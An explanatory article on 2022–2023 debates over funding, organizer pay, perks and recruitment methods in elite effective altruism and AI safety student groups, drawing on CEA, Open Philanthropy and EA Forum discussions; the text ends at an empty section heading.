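# Debates over funding and recruitment in elite effective altruism and AI safety student groups

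## What the student groups did and who paid for them by 2022

Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement try to find and act on the best ways to do good with limited money and time. Early on, that mostly meant earning well and giving to charities in poor countries. Many members have since adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. They have also turned to risks from advanced AI.

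Universities are one of the main recruiting grounds for effective altruism (EA). The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports EA groups and runs EA conferences and the EA Forum, a discussion site. In December 2022 it took a census of groups, and 150 university groups replied that they were active. Their number had roughly doubled in two years, according to *Growth and engagement in EA groups*, CEA's write-up of the results. In 2022 and 2023, organizers and critics argued publicly about whether money was drawing the wrong people into these groups, and whether students who ended up working on AI safety had reasoned their way there or followed their friends.

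### From the stall to the career

From the outside, an EA group looks like any other student club. In autumn 2021, CEA's starter programme had organizers of new groups begin with a stall at the club fair, an introductory talk and an introductory fellowship. The fellowship, which most members join through, is a student-led discussion course that lasts several weeks and pays no stipend. Columbia's is called the Arete Fellowship. Groups also commonly give away books, often *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival.

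Organizers then met one-to-one with the participants who seemed keenest, usually to discuss their plans after graduation. A retreat of a few days might follow, usually with expenses paid. After that, students could get free tickets and travel to EA conferences. The last step was a career in a field the movement considered a priority (AI safety, biosecurity, meat substitutes) or a job running the group and recruiting the next year's students.

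In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an EA career-advice organization, Kuhan Jeyapragasan recalled feeling intimidated at the Stanford group's meetings and using homework as an excuse to skip them. In 2019, Jeyapragasan took the place of another member who could not attend a CEA retreat for organizers. Jeyapragasan learned there that CEA paid people to run groups, and later became a paid organizer.

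AI safety groups are clubs that teach students about risks from advanced AI and steer them toward work on those risks. They often grew out of EA groups. Gabriel Mukobi joined Stanford's EA club while mainly concerned with animal welfare, and in summer 2022 announced a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment. The Washington Post reported in July 2023 (reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News) that Mukobi planned to recruit a broad group of students and then "funnel" the most promising toward the field. Mukobi's email advertising the group's seminar promised free boba tea and did not mention EA.

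CEA judged a group by how many "highly engaged EAs" it produced, meaning people who understood EA principles, reasoned well and were taking significant action based on those principles, especially in choosing a career. The target for a well-staffed campus was at least eight new ones a year. The 2022 census used a cruder test, counting anyone who had spent 100 hours with EA material and taken some significant action. By that test, the average across university and other groups rose from 6 engaged members in 2020 to 12 in 2022, while total attendance at the median group stayed flat. These are organizers' own estimates, and only 57% of responding groups gave one. The thirteen groups with the most engaged members all had paid staff equivalent to at least one full-time organizer, though CEA conceded that the groups' success may have attracted the funding rather than resulted from it.

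### Why the elite universities

When CEA advertised for full-time campus organizers in late 2021, it argued that talented and altruistic people cluster at top universities, and that they are there at the last age when most people seriously consider many different careers. It also estimated what an organizer could achieve. It assumed that each highly engaged graduate creates $2 million of extra value a year for forty years, discounted at 20% a year. That stream is worth about $10 million today, so an organizer who produces ten such graduates in a year creates about $100 million of value. CEA's own figure was around $80 million, which is close to the result if the stream starts a year late. CEA added that the real number was lower, perhaps several times lower, because some of those students would have found EA anyway. The result depends almost entirely on the $2 million figure, which came from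 a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours of what people in the most impactful jobs achieve.

The evidence for focusing on elite campuses came from a survey by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of these groups. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which is now called Coefficient Giving. The survey asked 217 people what had helped them most, choosing people whose careers Open Philanthropy expected to be unusually valuable from a longtermist point of view. Local groups came up more often than anything else, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the impact credited to groups of any kind.

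That is weaker support than it sounds, because everyone in the sample had already reached the end of the route. The survey could not count students who took the same course and drifted off. When Open Philanthropy's Claire Zabel later summarized its research by share of credit, EA groups received 6–7% of the credit respondents gave to all EA-related sources. Student groups received two thirds to three quarters of that, or about 4–5% of the total. The two descriptions leave quite different impressions, but both can be true if people divided their credit among many influences.

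Some readers of CEA's advertisement doubted the focus on university rank. One commenter pointed out that roughly a third of Nobel prizes had gone to people with first degrees from outside the world's top hundred universities. Another replied that concentration is what matters, because an organizer with limited hours will meet more such people at Princeton than at a large state university, even if the state university has plenty.

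CEA kept a list of "focus universities", chosen mainly for the expected influence of an average graduate. In autumn 2021 the list included 17 universities, among them Harvard, Oxford, Stanford, Columbia, Swarthmore and Hong Kong University. Thirteen had a paid organizer for that school year, up from six the year before.

### Who paid

CEA's Community Building Grants were an early source of pay for organizers. Each grant lasted a year, and CEA later apologized that this had left some recipients afraid of losing both their income and a career they cared about if they fell short of opaque standards. For universities, CEA replaced the grants with the Campus Specialist programme, which it was advertising in late 2021. CEA would employ specialists for at least two years, with a US starting salary of $66,900 to $80,000 for someone with no work experience. It also offered paid internships to students.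 CEA wanted at least a dozen "Campus Centres" by 2024, each with an office and full-time staff, and told applicants they could be managing a multi-million-dollar budget within three years.

A commenter from One for the World, a charity that also works on campuses, estimated that this could total $17 million to $54 million a year across the 17 schools, and asked how any other organization would avoid being eclipsed. Another commenter asked how much CEA planned to spend on each campus. CEA's staff answered that one group was already looking to spend about $1 million a year, and that they were "pretty confident" CEA would fund a specialist who had a good use for $3 million in 2025. Their examples of uses included weekly mini-conferences and large retreats run by an outside events company.

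The EA Infrastructure Fund, a separate grantmaker, was also paying student groups at the time, mostly in much smaller amounts. In *September-December 2021*, Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues listed the grants it had approved over those four months. UCLA's group received $17,380 for the autumn and $25,098 for the winter to cover organizers and discussion leaders, six introductory fellowship groups, weekly dinners and a research programme. St Andrews received $3,100 to pay student mentors, and Swarthmore received $1,600. A retreat for newcomers from Penn and three nearby colleges cost $8,075. A few grants were far larger, including $200,000 to Cambridge Effective Altruism for office space, discussion leaders and full-time staff, and $60,000 in salary and accommodation for one person to move to Boston for six months and build up the communities at Harvard and MIT.

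Within a year both funders had handed most of this work to Open Philanthropy. CEA dropped the Campus Specialist programme in 2022, saying it had tried to serve elite campuses, new groups and city groups at once and had served the elite campuses worst. Full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford had rated its help at 4.2 out of 7 on average, against 5.1 for help from elsewhere. CEA also suspected that it had discouraged others from trying things by seeming to own the field. It called the change tactical and said it was no less enthusiastic about campus work.

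The EA Infrastructure Fund followed in August. It was short of staff, and its managers thought that choosing student organizers had become a high-stakes decision better left to a funder with time to think about strategy. They expected Open Philanthropy to be somewhat more selective, accepting about 68% of applicants, whereas the fund had accepted just under 85% of university groups. They also acknowledged that concentrating more of the decisions in one funder would make mistakes more likely to be correlated.

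The new money came from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget through two programmes. The University Organizer Fellowship paid people to run student groups, and the Century Fellowship gave a few people early in their careers two years of support for ambitious projects, which could include running a group full-time. When Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy announced the programmes in August 2022, they opened the first to organizers at any university in the world, and to groups on AI safety, existential risk, rationality or forecasting as well as EA. Zabel thought that plenty of people could see the point of preventing extinction with "no fancy philosophy needed". She also thought that an AI safety club could pay its organizers well without looking odd, because people associate AI with well-paid tech work and the club doesn't claim to be the best possible use of money.

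FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by the EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, also funded longtermist projects in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. The exchange collapsed that November, and the fund's grants stopped.

### The $80,000 organizer

The Washington Post reported that undergraduate leaders received "as much as $80,000 a year", plus money for health insurance and group expenses. That figure has been associated with the Organizer Fellowship ever since. The article's figures appear below beside the terms Open Philanthropy published for the Organizer Fellowship and those on its *Century Fellowship* page.

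| | Washington Post | Organizer Fellowship | Century Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly pay | Up to $80,000 for undergraduates | $45,000–$80,000 for US undergraduates working full-time; less, in proportion, for part-timers | From $100,000; undergraduates generally excluded |
| Health insurance | $14,500 | $14,050, for full-time US fellows only | $14,050 in the US |
| Group expenses | Up to $100,000 | Commonly $2,000–$40,000 | $100,000 for those supporting student groups, more on request |

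The $80,000 figure is real, but it was the top of the starting range for an undergraduate working full-time, which hardly any student can do while taking classes. Open Philanthropy noted in a later version of the terms that most grants went to people working 15 hours a week or less. At the top rate, 15 hours a week for all twelve months comes to about $30,000. The later version quoted hourly equivalents of $21 to $27 for part-time US undergraduates. At $27 an hour, a student organizing 15 hours a week for a thirty-week academic year would have made about $12,000, which is good money for a campus job but far less than $80,000. The $100,000 for expenses matches the Century Fellowship's terms, so the article seems to have combined two programmes, unless the Organizer Fellowship had different terms in July 2023.

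Stipends depended on expected hours, the fellow's role and experience, and local living costs. Open Philanthropy generally paid them as lump-sum grants rather than employing the fellows. Fellows could spend a tenth of their paid time learning about their group's subject. Separate funding covered food and supplies for events, and group leaders could request pay for helpers working under ten hours a week.

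Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.9 million for Organizer Fellows between 2022 and April 2024. The money was spread across more than a hundred places, from Harvard and Oxford to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe, an average of under $60,000 each. Organizers no longer had to be at a focus university to get funding. Open Philanthropy closed the Century Fellowship to applicants in September 2023, and it later passed the funding of AI safety groups' organizers to a smaller organization, as Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* announced.

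### What Open Philanthropy worried about in advance

Complaints about lavish spending were already circulating that spring, and Bergal and Zabel's announcement included a long list of ways the programme might go wrong. Zabel's main worry was that better pay would attract people who did not share the funder's goals. Zabel wrote that this was fine in principle, because "we're funding work, not feelings", but a group's results are hard to measure and Open Philanthropy had little capacity to check them, so it had to rely on organizers' sincerity more than it would in a job with visible output. However, Zabel had also heard many stories of low pay putting off promising people.

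Another concern was that the money might do more good elsewhere. Zabel argued that, leaving the other risks aside, raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour was worth it if it made a very strong group, rather than a middling one, just five percentage points more likely. Open Philanthropy did not publish the estimates behind this, but CEA's numbers allow a rough estimate. An extra $15 an hour, for 15 hours a week over thirty weeks, is $6,750. If a very strong group produces eight highly engaged people a year and a middling one produces four, a five-point better chance yields an expected 0.2 additional people, at about $34,000 per person. For anyone who values that person's career in the millions of dollars, almost any plausible wage is worth paying. Harms that this calculation leaves out, such as insincere recruits or a worse culture, could still outweigh the benefits.

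Zabel preferred to explain unusual spending rather than avoid it for fear of disapproval. Zabel thought this had worked fairly well so far, especially with the people whose opinions mattered most to Open Philanthropy's goals. Zabel had a weaker answer to the worry about support. Open Philanthropy was offering money without mentoring or retreats, had fewer staff set aside for student groups than CEA had previously, and was funding young people who often had no manager.

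Bergal most wanted organizers who were open-minded and understood the group's subject well, with enough social skill not to put people off. Bergal saw ambition as a bonus, but as a danger in organizers who understood the ideas poorly, because they would misrepresent those ideas to more students. When someone on the EA Forum asked whether community builders needed more ambition or more truth-seeking, Bergal chose truth-seeking and said it was not close, because university EA groups had just been through a big push toward ambition. Bergal also advised groups to keep a small core that discussed the ideas seriously, and to put less effort into attracting more people.

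By then Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 (60%) of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly. Bergal acknowledged that the bar for funding might prove too high or too low. If it was too low, the programme could have made the movement less appealing to the people it most wanted to attract and damaged the trust that let its members work together.

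## The argument over generous spending, spring 2022

Nathan Young had lived on about $12,000 a year for several years after university. In March 2022, Young wrote in the EA Forum post *I feel anxious that there is all this money around* that it felt surreal to consider applying for a salary five times that size. Young had seen little evidence that the big funders had lowered their standards, but thought an ordinary member could get $10,000 more easily than a year before, and worried that outsiders would see the movement as full of grifters.

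George Rosenfeld spelled out this unease on 12 April in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022). "Optics" means appearances, and "epistemics" is the movement's word for how well a person or group forms and tests beliefs. Rosenfeld, who had flown across the Atlantic to an EA conference at the movement's expense, thought most of the spending was probably justified and should probably continue. But he worried that it could do damage even if it was good value, and he had only tentative ideas about how to limit that damage. Within four days, a reader congratulated him on the most upvoted post in the Forum's history.

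### How the spending looked

Rosenfeld remembered meet-ups where members bonded over their discomfort at eating in fancy restaurants, because the money could have gone to charity. Now groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners, and organizers heard that running a free retreat was one of the most useful things they could do. People asked him whether his flights were a good use of EA money, or whether sending privileged students to an Airbnb for the weekend was really the most effective way to spend it. He answered questions like these more often than the standard objections to EA. Some came from committed group members, and one came from a student who shared the movement's aims and might otherwise have been more involved, so the spending may have been driving away people the movement wanted to recruit.

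Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had the opposite reaction on first encountering EA. Hubinger was bothered by people's reluctance to pay for retreats, student groups and salaries even when the calculations clearly favoured it. They seemed to be behaving the way they imagined an altruist should, without thinking hard about what would help. Ben West added that job candidates asked why the pay wasn't higher, if the work was so important, more often than they asked why it was so high. But Sonia Albrecht, a student at the University of California, Davis, found frugality essential on a left-wing campus, where other students would otherwise have dismissed a moderate Democrat as not an altruist.

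These reports concern different audiences, so they don't contradict each other. They do show that members' own discomfort with the spending was a poor guide to how other people would react. As Ryan Carey pointed out to Rosenfeld's readers, a movement that had been frugal for years had already lost many of the people put off by frugality.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that the movement was losing a signal of altruism that was hard to fake, since few people will live cheaply and give away the rest of their income just to look good. Members can't prove their sincerity that way once the movement pays for their flights and dinners. Todd did not entirely regret the loss, because frugality had also led groups to skimp on things that were plainly worth the money, such as a bigger table at a student fair. It had also caused guilt and burnout and put off people with dependents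 or from poor families. He suggested new signals, including giving away 10% of one's income, focusing intensely on the top priority and "nerding out" about doing good. Most of these are easier to fake than frugality. One reader objected that a person can nerd out endlessly without helping anyone.

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of CEA, took up the same point on 10 May in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022). He found it easier to believe in someone's altruism if they lived on rice and beans than if they flew business class, and he thought students who found extravagance distasteful were being perfectly rational. He attributed most of the trouble to avoidable mistakes, and advised against luxury on campuses and joking about money. One of his examples of good signalling was Sam Bankman-Fried, who was a vegan and drove a Corolla. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX,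 collapsed six months later, so perhaps frugality was easier to fake than Todd and MacAskill supposed.

By August the press had noticed the change. Axios' *Effective altruism* (2022) described a movement that had started with veganism and giving away most of one's earnings, and about ten years later had billionaire donors and six-figure incomes.

### What the money did to judgment

EA members used to give away much of their income, and most people found the ideas off-putting, so those who joined had usually thought hard and been convinced. Rosenfeld described a hypothetical first-year student in 2022 who becomes curious after reading a free copy of *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's introduction to EA. The student learns that anyone who builds a longtermist group will get paid for their time, flown to conferences and given whatever resources they can use. Rosenfeld asked how long this student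 would spend looking for flaws in longtermism, and how likely the student would be to walk away if not quite sure.

Rosenfeld argued that people who aren't lying are still very good at finding honest-seeming reasons for whatever suits them. He thought longtermism was especially exposed to this because it was the best-funded part of EA, had the most complex philosophy, and got the weakest feedback on whether a project was working. He had spoken to several organizers who weren't convinced of longtermism but followed the money anyway.

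A commenter, Michael Chen, pointed out that new EA groups could get these perks whether or not they were longtermist. But Chen added that so much free food and travel is hard to justify if the money could go to the global poor instead, and much easier to justify if one of the guests might help prevent human extinction. Organizers who have already accepted the perks therefore have another reason to accept longtermism.

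Another commenter was choosing between summer plans and found it difficult to ignore that one of them, an internship, paid £11,000 more than the others. A reader replied that the commenter shouldn't ignore the money, because it showed which work donors thought more important. That is a fair point if the donors are right. But if everyone is guided by pay, and a few grantmakers set the pay, the whole movement relies on those few people's judgment, which was one of Rosenfeld's fears. He also noted that people who lived on EA money would find it harder to publish criticism like his.

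MacAskill shared the concern, though he guessed that deference to people with a reputation for being smart was a bigger problem than grants. He wanted more independent criticism and more sources of funding. His main example of more funding sources was the FTX Future Fund's scheme for letting many people give out its money, which spread the decisions among more people but still relied on one fortune.

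### Poorer students

Pay also affects who can run a group. Jan-Willem van Putten told Rosenfeld's readers that many people from lower-income families had decided against EA careers because the pay was too low and insecure. Similarly, a student who needs a campus job can't give ten hours a week to a club without pay, so unpaid groups end up being run by students with money. Rosenfeld himself had listed making participation possible for people with less money as a benefit of the new funding.

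Two other commenters thought the benefit was smaller than it looked. One argued that recruiting at elite universities gave most of the money to privileged students, while students at state schools and community colleges never heard about the free trips. The other thought, from personal experience, that good salaries and healthcare let more people take part, but that lavish events could alienate anyone whose close family was struggling. Wages and perks such as restaurant dinners need separate defences, because only wages replace income that a poorer student would have to earn somewhere else.

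### The Harvard retreat survey

Almost all the evidence so far was anecdotal. One commenter complained that Rosenfeld had based his claim about "many" uncomfortable members on two blog posts and the mixed reactions in their comments, and asked for a proper survey.

Trevor Levin, an organizer of Harvard's EA group, shared results from an anonymous survey of participants in the group's all-expenses-paid spring retreat. All 18 respondents rated how uncomfortable the spending made them on a scale of 1 to 10. The mean was 3.1, the median was 3, and the most common answer was 1. When asked whether the retreat made them feel more or less like being part of the EA community, they gave a mean of 8.3. Nobody suggested spending less on the next retreat, and several people proposed additions that would cost more.

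One person rated their discomfort at 9 but also praised the planning, gave a 9 for wanting to be part of the community, and asked for daily Covid tests, which would have raised the cost. Another reader wondered whether this respondent had read the scale backwards, and Levin thought this more likely than not. If the respondent meant 2, the mean discomfort rating falls to about 2.7.

The survey is decent evidence that the spending did not upset the people who came. But as Levin acknowledged, they had all accepted a free retreat, whereas Rosenfeld was worried about students who would stay away. The survey is even less useful for judging whether the perks swayed attendees' judgment. Organizers hope a retreat will leave people keener on the community, but people would also leave keener if the perks had persuaded them.

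Other organizers had heard more complaints. Ben Schifman reported that people at catered events had written in their feedback that the expense did not fit EA values, though it was unclear whether any of them had left for that reason. He suggested comparing attendance at similar events with and without catering, which would have been a better test than asking the guests.

### What one recruit is worth

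The founder of a new group at the University of Illinois described the funding from a recipient's perspective in *Big EA and its infinite money printer*. "Big EA" was the club's name for CEA, Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and similar organizations. The founder first dealt with them through an online science contest for students, which a high-schooler ran with Open Philanthropy's money. The contest charged no entry fee, offered $28,000 in prizes and paid question readers $25 an hour. Similar contests rely on volunteers, and the founder thought half that wage would have attracted enough staff.

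As the founder understood it, Open Philanthropy valued one person's switch to a career in AI safety research at $20 million. At that value, a $100,000 contest would break even if it had a 0.5% chance of causing one switch. With about 800 contestants, that is a chance of about one in 160,000 for each.

The founder later doubted the $20 million figure, which was probably a misremembered estimate for a "very good" researcher. A commenter recalled an average closer to $3 million, with $20 million for someone spectacular. At $3 million, the contest needs about a 3.3% chance of causing a switch, or one in 24,000 per contestant. That is nearly seven times the chance needed at $20 million, though it still sounds small. But only switches that would not have happened anyway count, and the founder did not report any.

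MacAskill made a similar calculation for retreats. If a place costs $200 and might inspire the guest to earn a fortune and give away $100 million, the retreat breaks even when the chance of that is one in 500,000. He thought the real chance was far higher. This was part of his larger argument that the movement could do harm by spending badly or waste an extraordinary opportunity by spending too little. He thought the second more likely, partly because people get criticized for projects that go wrong but hardly ever for projects they never start. He also estimated that EA had raised more than $30 billion for an outlay of about $200 million. Much of the $30 billion was Bankman-Fried's fortune, which disappeared that November, although MacAskill had thought the return looked very good even without FTX.

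Calculations like these can justify almost any spending, as can Zabel's case for paying organizers more. By this reasoning, the contest is worth funding whether its staff earn $25 an hour or half that. Peter Wallich, another of Rosenfeld's commenters, argued that a thing's value is no reason to overpay for it. Someone had offered to spend about $140 of EA money on Uber rides so that Wallich could meet them, but the meeting turned out to be a half-hour list of questions, which worked fine on Zoom. MacAskill agreed that groups should take the cheaper option when it works equally well, but in practice they often did not look for one. Levin had seen organizers go from the sensible view that a group shouldn't spend half an hour of a meeting saving $10 on food to the view that one organizer shouldn't spend a few hours saving thousands.

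Jack Lewars, who had also commented on Rosenfeld's post, asked CEA and the FTX Future Fund to publish the rough calculations behind their spending. Lewars repeated a story, flagged as anonymous hearsay, about a student group that told CEA it needed no money and got $5,000 for dinners anyway. CEA's groups team answered that it made too many small grants to publish a calculation for each. It compared itself with companies like McKinsey and Goldman Sachs, which it believed spent about $1 million a year on recruiting at each of their target universities. One reader asked why CEA used McKinsey's budget as the benchmark rather than the good the same money could do elsewhere in EA. CEA planned to spend much less than those companies in 2022, about $1.5 million across some 75 campuses, or $20,000 each.

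### Pretending to believe

Rosenfeld had mentioned in passing conversations about "pretending" to be EA for a free trip, though he wasn't sure they were serious. A newcomer to the Forum who posted as CitizenTen had already made this the subject of *The Vultures Are Circling* on 6 April. CitizenTen had heard of people feigning interest in a cause to get a grant, and of online chat groups devoted to gaming the application process. CitizenTen applied Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. If funders reward signs of commitment, applicants will learn to produce them.

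When readers asked for evidence, CitizenTen admitted to having only hearsay, anecdotes and conversations, and agreed that the problem was not yet common. CitizenTen did not want funders to become stricter, test applicants' loyalty or stop backing young people. The post proposed no remedy. *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* later quoted its warning at length, when the movement was again expecting billions.

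The Illinois founder thought the fear of fakers was overdone, because most people who took the money without being devoted to EA were not faking anything. The founder described four kinds of fund-seeker. True believers want to do the most good and hope Big EA will help them. Coincidental allies already care about something Big EA happens to fund, like the club member with a pet interest in securing the electrical grid. Sympathizers think the work is worthwhile but would do it only for pay. Literal grifters misrepresent their beliefs or their work.

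Only the last group troubled the founder much, though the allies and sympathizers might not follow if the funders' priorities changed. Most of the Illinois club were sympathizers. They typically thought somebody should do this work (except AI safety), but they had careers at Amazon or Nvidia to pursue. They would not have come to meetings without free food. Seven of them went to an EA conference in Boston and returned with, if anything, a slightly lower opinion of EA, because of all the talk about AI. They considered retreats decadent. Free travel had not bought these students' agreement, which counts a little against Rosenfeld's fear. But the founder, who was still undecided about longtermism, could feel the personal advantage in supporting it.

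Ben Kuhn thought grift was the biggest risk. Kuhn had been co-president of Harvard's EA group in 2014, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, and in May 2022 was thinking about how organizations go bad as they grow. Kuhn argued that the movement could survive if grifters only took half the money, since it would still be half as effective. But people who care only about money and power tend to get more of both than people who are also trying to do good. They prefer colleagues who won't expose them, and they have reason to distort the information that reaches leaders. Honest people find this unpleasant and leave. Without countermeasures, Kuhn expected the movement to end up close to 100% grift.

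Kuhn's evidence came mostly from companies, such as the case of a manager who won promotion even though senior colleagues had signed a memo against it. The evidence from EA itself was some second-hand remarks and one grant recipient who admitted to having only a tenuous case by the donor's own standards. This is thin support for such a drastic prediction. One reader thought even 25% was near the worst case. Another pointed out that scarce funding also encourages pretence, since a company that hires only the best interviewees will get people who have rehearsed their answers.

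Several people replied that grants were hard to win and that nobody could keep getting them without results. MacAskill noted that the Future Fund had rejected over 95% of applicants in its recent open call. But the EA Infrastructure Fund had been accepting most student groups that applied, and Open Philanthropy had little capacity to check the groups' results.

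## The argument over persuasion, retreats and groupthink, 2022–2023

Two days after MacAskill's post on funding, the argument turned from money to recruiting. In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, posted on the EA Forum on 12 May 2022, Theo Hawking argued that student groups were driving away some of the people EA most needed. Hawking had known about EA for years before university, but the local group seemed to be trying too hard. It offered newcomers walks with a committee member who would explain EA and give career advice, which reminded Hawking of student religious groups. Other students warned that EA wanted to trick people into signing away their future income. Hawking stayed away and reconsidered only later, through older members who thought carefully and never tried to convert anyone.

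### Scripts, records and targets

Some organizers introduced EA by reading from a prepared script. Some also kept notes on their conversations with students in a CRM, a database sales teams use to track customers, without asking the students first. Hawking was struck that many organizers didn't find this odd. One of Hawking's friends said he would "run far" from almost any group that tried to recruit him with a speech somebody else had written, however harmless its beliefs. An organizer admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them. Some organizers had known about EA for less than ten months.

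Hawking blamed the use of highly engaged EAs as a target. CEA's strategists wanted a larger movement that also reasoned well and worked well together, but a second-year student was likely to hear only that they should make other people enthusiastic and that the highly engaged EAs would be counted at the end of the year. This is another example of Goodhart's law, applied to organizers rather than grant applicants. CEA's definition of a highly engaged EA included good reasoning, but that is hard to count, and the census that December left it out.

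To illustrate the target's possible effect, Hawking imagined two students at their first fellowship session. Alice has argued with communists, crypto enthusiasts and the alt-right, and she knows that a case she can't answer on the spot may still be wrong. When she disputes some of the session's assumptions, the discussion leaders thank her, don't really answer, and keep building on those assumptions for the rest of the session, which leaves her unimpressed. Bob has come to university without much idea of what to do with his life, and would secretly like someone to tell him. He wants the arguments to be right, because then he can be a good person and do important work with close friends who share his values, and he isn't sure how he would tell if they were wrong. An organizer who needs more highly engaged EAs will be tempted to spend the next hour with Bob.

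Yet when EA's leaders listed the skills the movement lacked, government and policy expertise came first, the ability to work out what matters most came third, and AI expertise came sixth. Alice's habit of finding flaws in arguments is close to the skill ranked third. Hawking accepted that full commitment matters in AI safety, where one researcher may be worth more than a hundred sympathetic onlookers. It is less clear that one committed member in government is worth more than a hundred civil servants who have thought about the ideas and would take a call, though committed members are much easier to count.

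### How small filters could add up

Hawking feared that every group would lose slightly too many Alices in the same way. Losing a few at one university would hardly matter. Suppose equal numbers of Alices and Bobs visit the stall, and at each later step an Alice is 90% as likely as a Bob to continue. After one step there are 47 Alices for every 53 Bobs, which nobody would notice. After five steps (the talk, the fellowship, the retreat, the conference and the committee) the split is 37 to 63. The 90% is invented, but the example shows how a bias too small to notice at any single event could shape the committee.

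The problem gets worse from year to year if Bobs recruit in ways that appeal to other Bobs, but not otherwise, because each autumn brings new Alices. Hawking thought Bobs would recruit this way, since organizers inspire new organizers who like their methods. Growth speeds this up. If each organizer produces ten highly engaged members a year, and two of those become organizers, the number of organizers doubles every year even if all the old ones quit. In a movement that doubles every year, half the members joined within the past year, so few people remember how things used to be.

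A reader of another 2022 post, which criticized organizers for spending too much time on marketing, described much the same loop. Other groups praised and copied the ones that grew fast, and a funder who counted engaged members would tend to get organizers who recruited more recruiters.

James, of the Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops for students, agreed with most of Hawking's advice but doubted the diagnosis. In James's view, most group leaders had a few hours a week between classes, most groups were too chaotic to optimize for anything, and leaders talked to Bob because it was easier. If so, dropping the target would not bring Alice back, and groups would need more help rather than less pressure. Another commenter had recently talked to organizers at Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Penn and Columbia and found them well aware that engaged students might not be capable. The organizers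 said they were looking for people who would do good research or start promising projects, although the commenter conceded that they might talk differently to other people.

One commenter raised a more basic objection, that Alice and Bob were made up. One could just as easily imagine "Cindy", a sceptic who is drawn to EA, and "Dennis", an aimless believer who goes to another stall. The commenter added that groups might also lose good people by trying too hard not to look like a cult. Hawking did have a real example for Alice, a friend at another university whose objections met the same polite non-answer. But the argument depends on Alices leaving more often than Bobs, and nobody had measured whether they did. Hawking suggested giving pizza to people who had dropped out of the fellowship in exchange for their feedback, which would have been a cheap way to start finding out.

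### The cult charge

The closest thing to a count came from someone who had been organizing in Cambridge since 2015. At the most recent freshers' fair before Hawking's post, a related but non-EA group had a stall just past the EA one. Its volunteers overheard about ten groups of three people saying they thought EA was a cult, which is 1–1.5% of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who came through. The percentage doesn't mean much, because many of those people may never have stopped at the EA stall, and the volunteers heard only what people said aloud as they passed. The share among students who had talked to EA's organizers could have been much higher.

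The person who invented Cindy and Dennis was not inclined to learn much from a few sarcastic 18-year-olds. He or she would rather hear from capable people who shared EA's goals and had thought hard about joining but decided against it. The Cambridge organizer answered that many students at the fair were older, that a lot of them seemed to have heard of EA before, and that more conscientious students would hear the jokes even if they didn't make them.

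When the organizer asked some friends of friends about the word "cult", they mentioned the free books, which were by longstanding members and felt like doctrine. They also thought that joining was all or nothing. Someone in London had heard the free books compared to free Bibles in 2018. The Boston meetups lent books instead of giving them away. But another commenter had collected more than 50 free books as a student, mostly at politics and economics events, and no one called those events cults. A data scientist who had just signed up for an online introductory course suspected that the books were only a convenient explanation. This newcomer was put off by how alike everyone seemed: young, steeped in the same authors and talking about AI safety.

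### Recruiting for AI safety

The Cambridge organizer had come to prefer groups focused on a single problem, which people could join without making EA part of their identity. By then, organizers were arguing about whether their EA groups should shift toward AI safety.

George Stiffman, who had co-led the EA club at the University of Southern California, argued in February 2022 that university community building was the wrong model for AI safety. The AI company Anthropic and the safety lab Redwood Research had recently received about a hundred applicants for each technical research job. Stiffman reasoned that a club can't easily hold together around a cause in which fewer than 1% of its members will find work, and that most of the organizers' effort would be wasted. Stiffman proposed building a recruiting pipeline specifically for those jobs instead, even if organizers had to leave their groups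 behind.

The 1% figure doesn't follow from the hiring figures. People apply to several places, few applicants come from student clubs, and Stiffman thought that employers would have hired more people if more had been qualified. One commenter blamed vague job advertisements for attracting so many unqualified applicants, and pointed out that ordinary AI clubs thrive even though good AI jobs are hard to get. Georgia Tech's year-old EA group already had more than 35 people in its AI safety course. Stiffman still thought that a central course run from Cambridge could do most of what a campus club did, while taking far less of the organizers' time.

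In June, a Georgia Tech organizer who posted as "mic" argued for dedicated AI safety groups. Only 16 of more than 80 university EA groups were running substantial AI safety programmes, usually AGI Safety Fundamentals, a semester-long course that Richard Ngo, later of OpenAI, had put together in January 2021. Students met in groups of four to six for an hour and a half a week, after about two and a half hours of reading and exercises. Nine universities had run it that spring. The course could reach computer science students who would never have joined an EA group, since nothing in the name "effective altruism" relates to computers. mic also favoured leaving "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" out of the publicity, to seem more mainstream. That may well bring in more students, but it is hard to reconcile with Hawking's rule that organizers shouldn't do things that many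 people would find creepy if they knew.

That November, a former head of marketing for Columbia's EA group, posting as "Joshc", proposed that AI safety groups should imitate career clubs. A Columbia poster inviting students to talk about AI had brought in applicants, but not talented machine-learning students. Machine Learning at Berkeley had 50 members who spent 15 hours a week on courses and research projects. It accepted about 7% of applicants and paid nobody, including its organizers. It offered skills, publications and the company of other ambitious people, which students already wanted.

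An organizer at Oxford worried that if research projects came first, the group might end up training people who only wanted to make AI more powerful. Joshc suggested a technical training stage during which organizers could gauge who cared about safety, and added that the social atmosphere might be the main influence on members. If they talked about AI risk at socials and had dinner with safety researchers, they would probably come to care about safety too. Joshc was probably right, but this social influence was also what most troubled the next critic from Columbia.

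### Dave Banerjee and the syllabus

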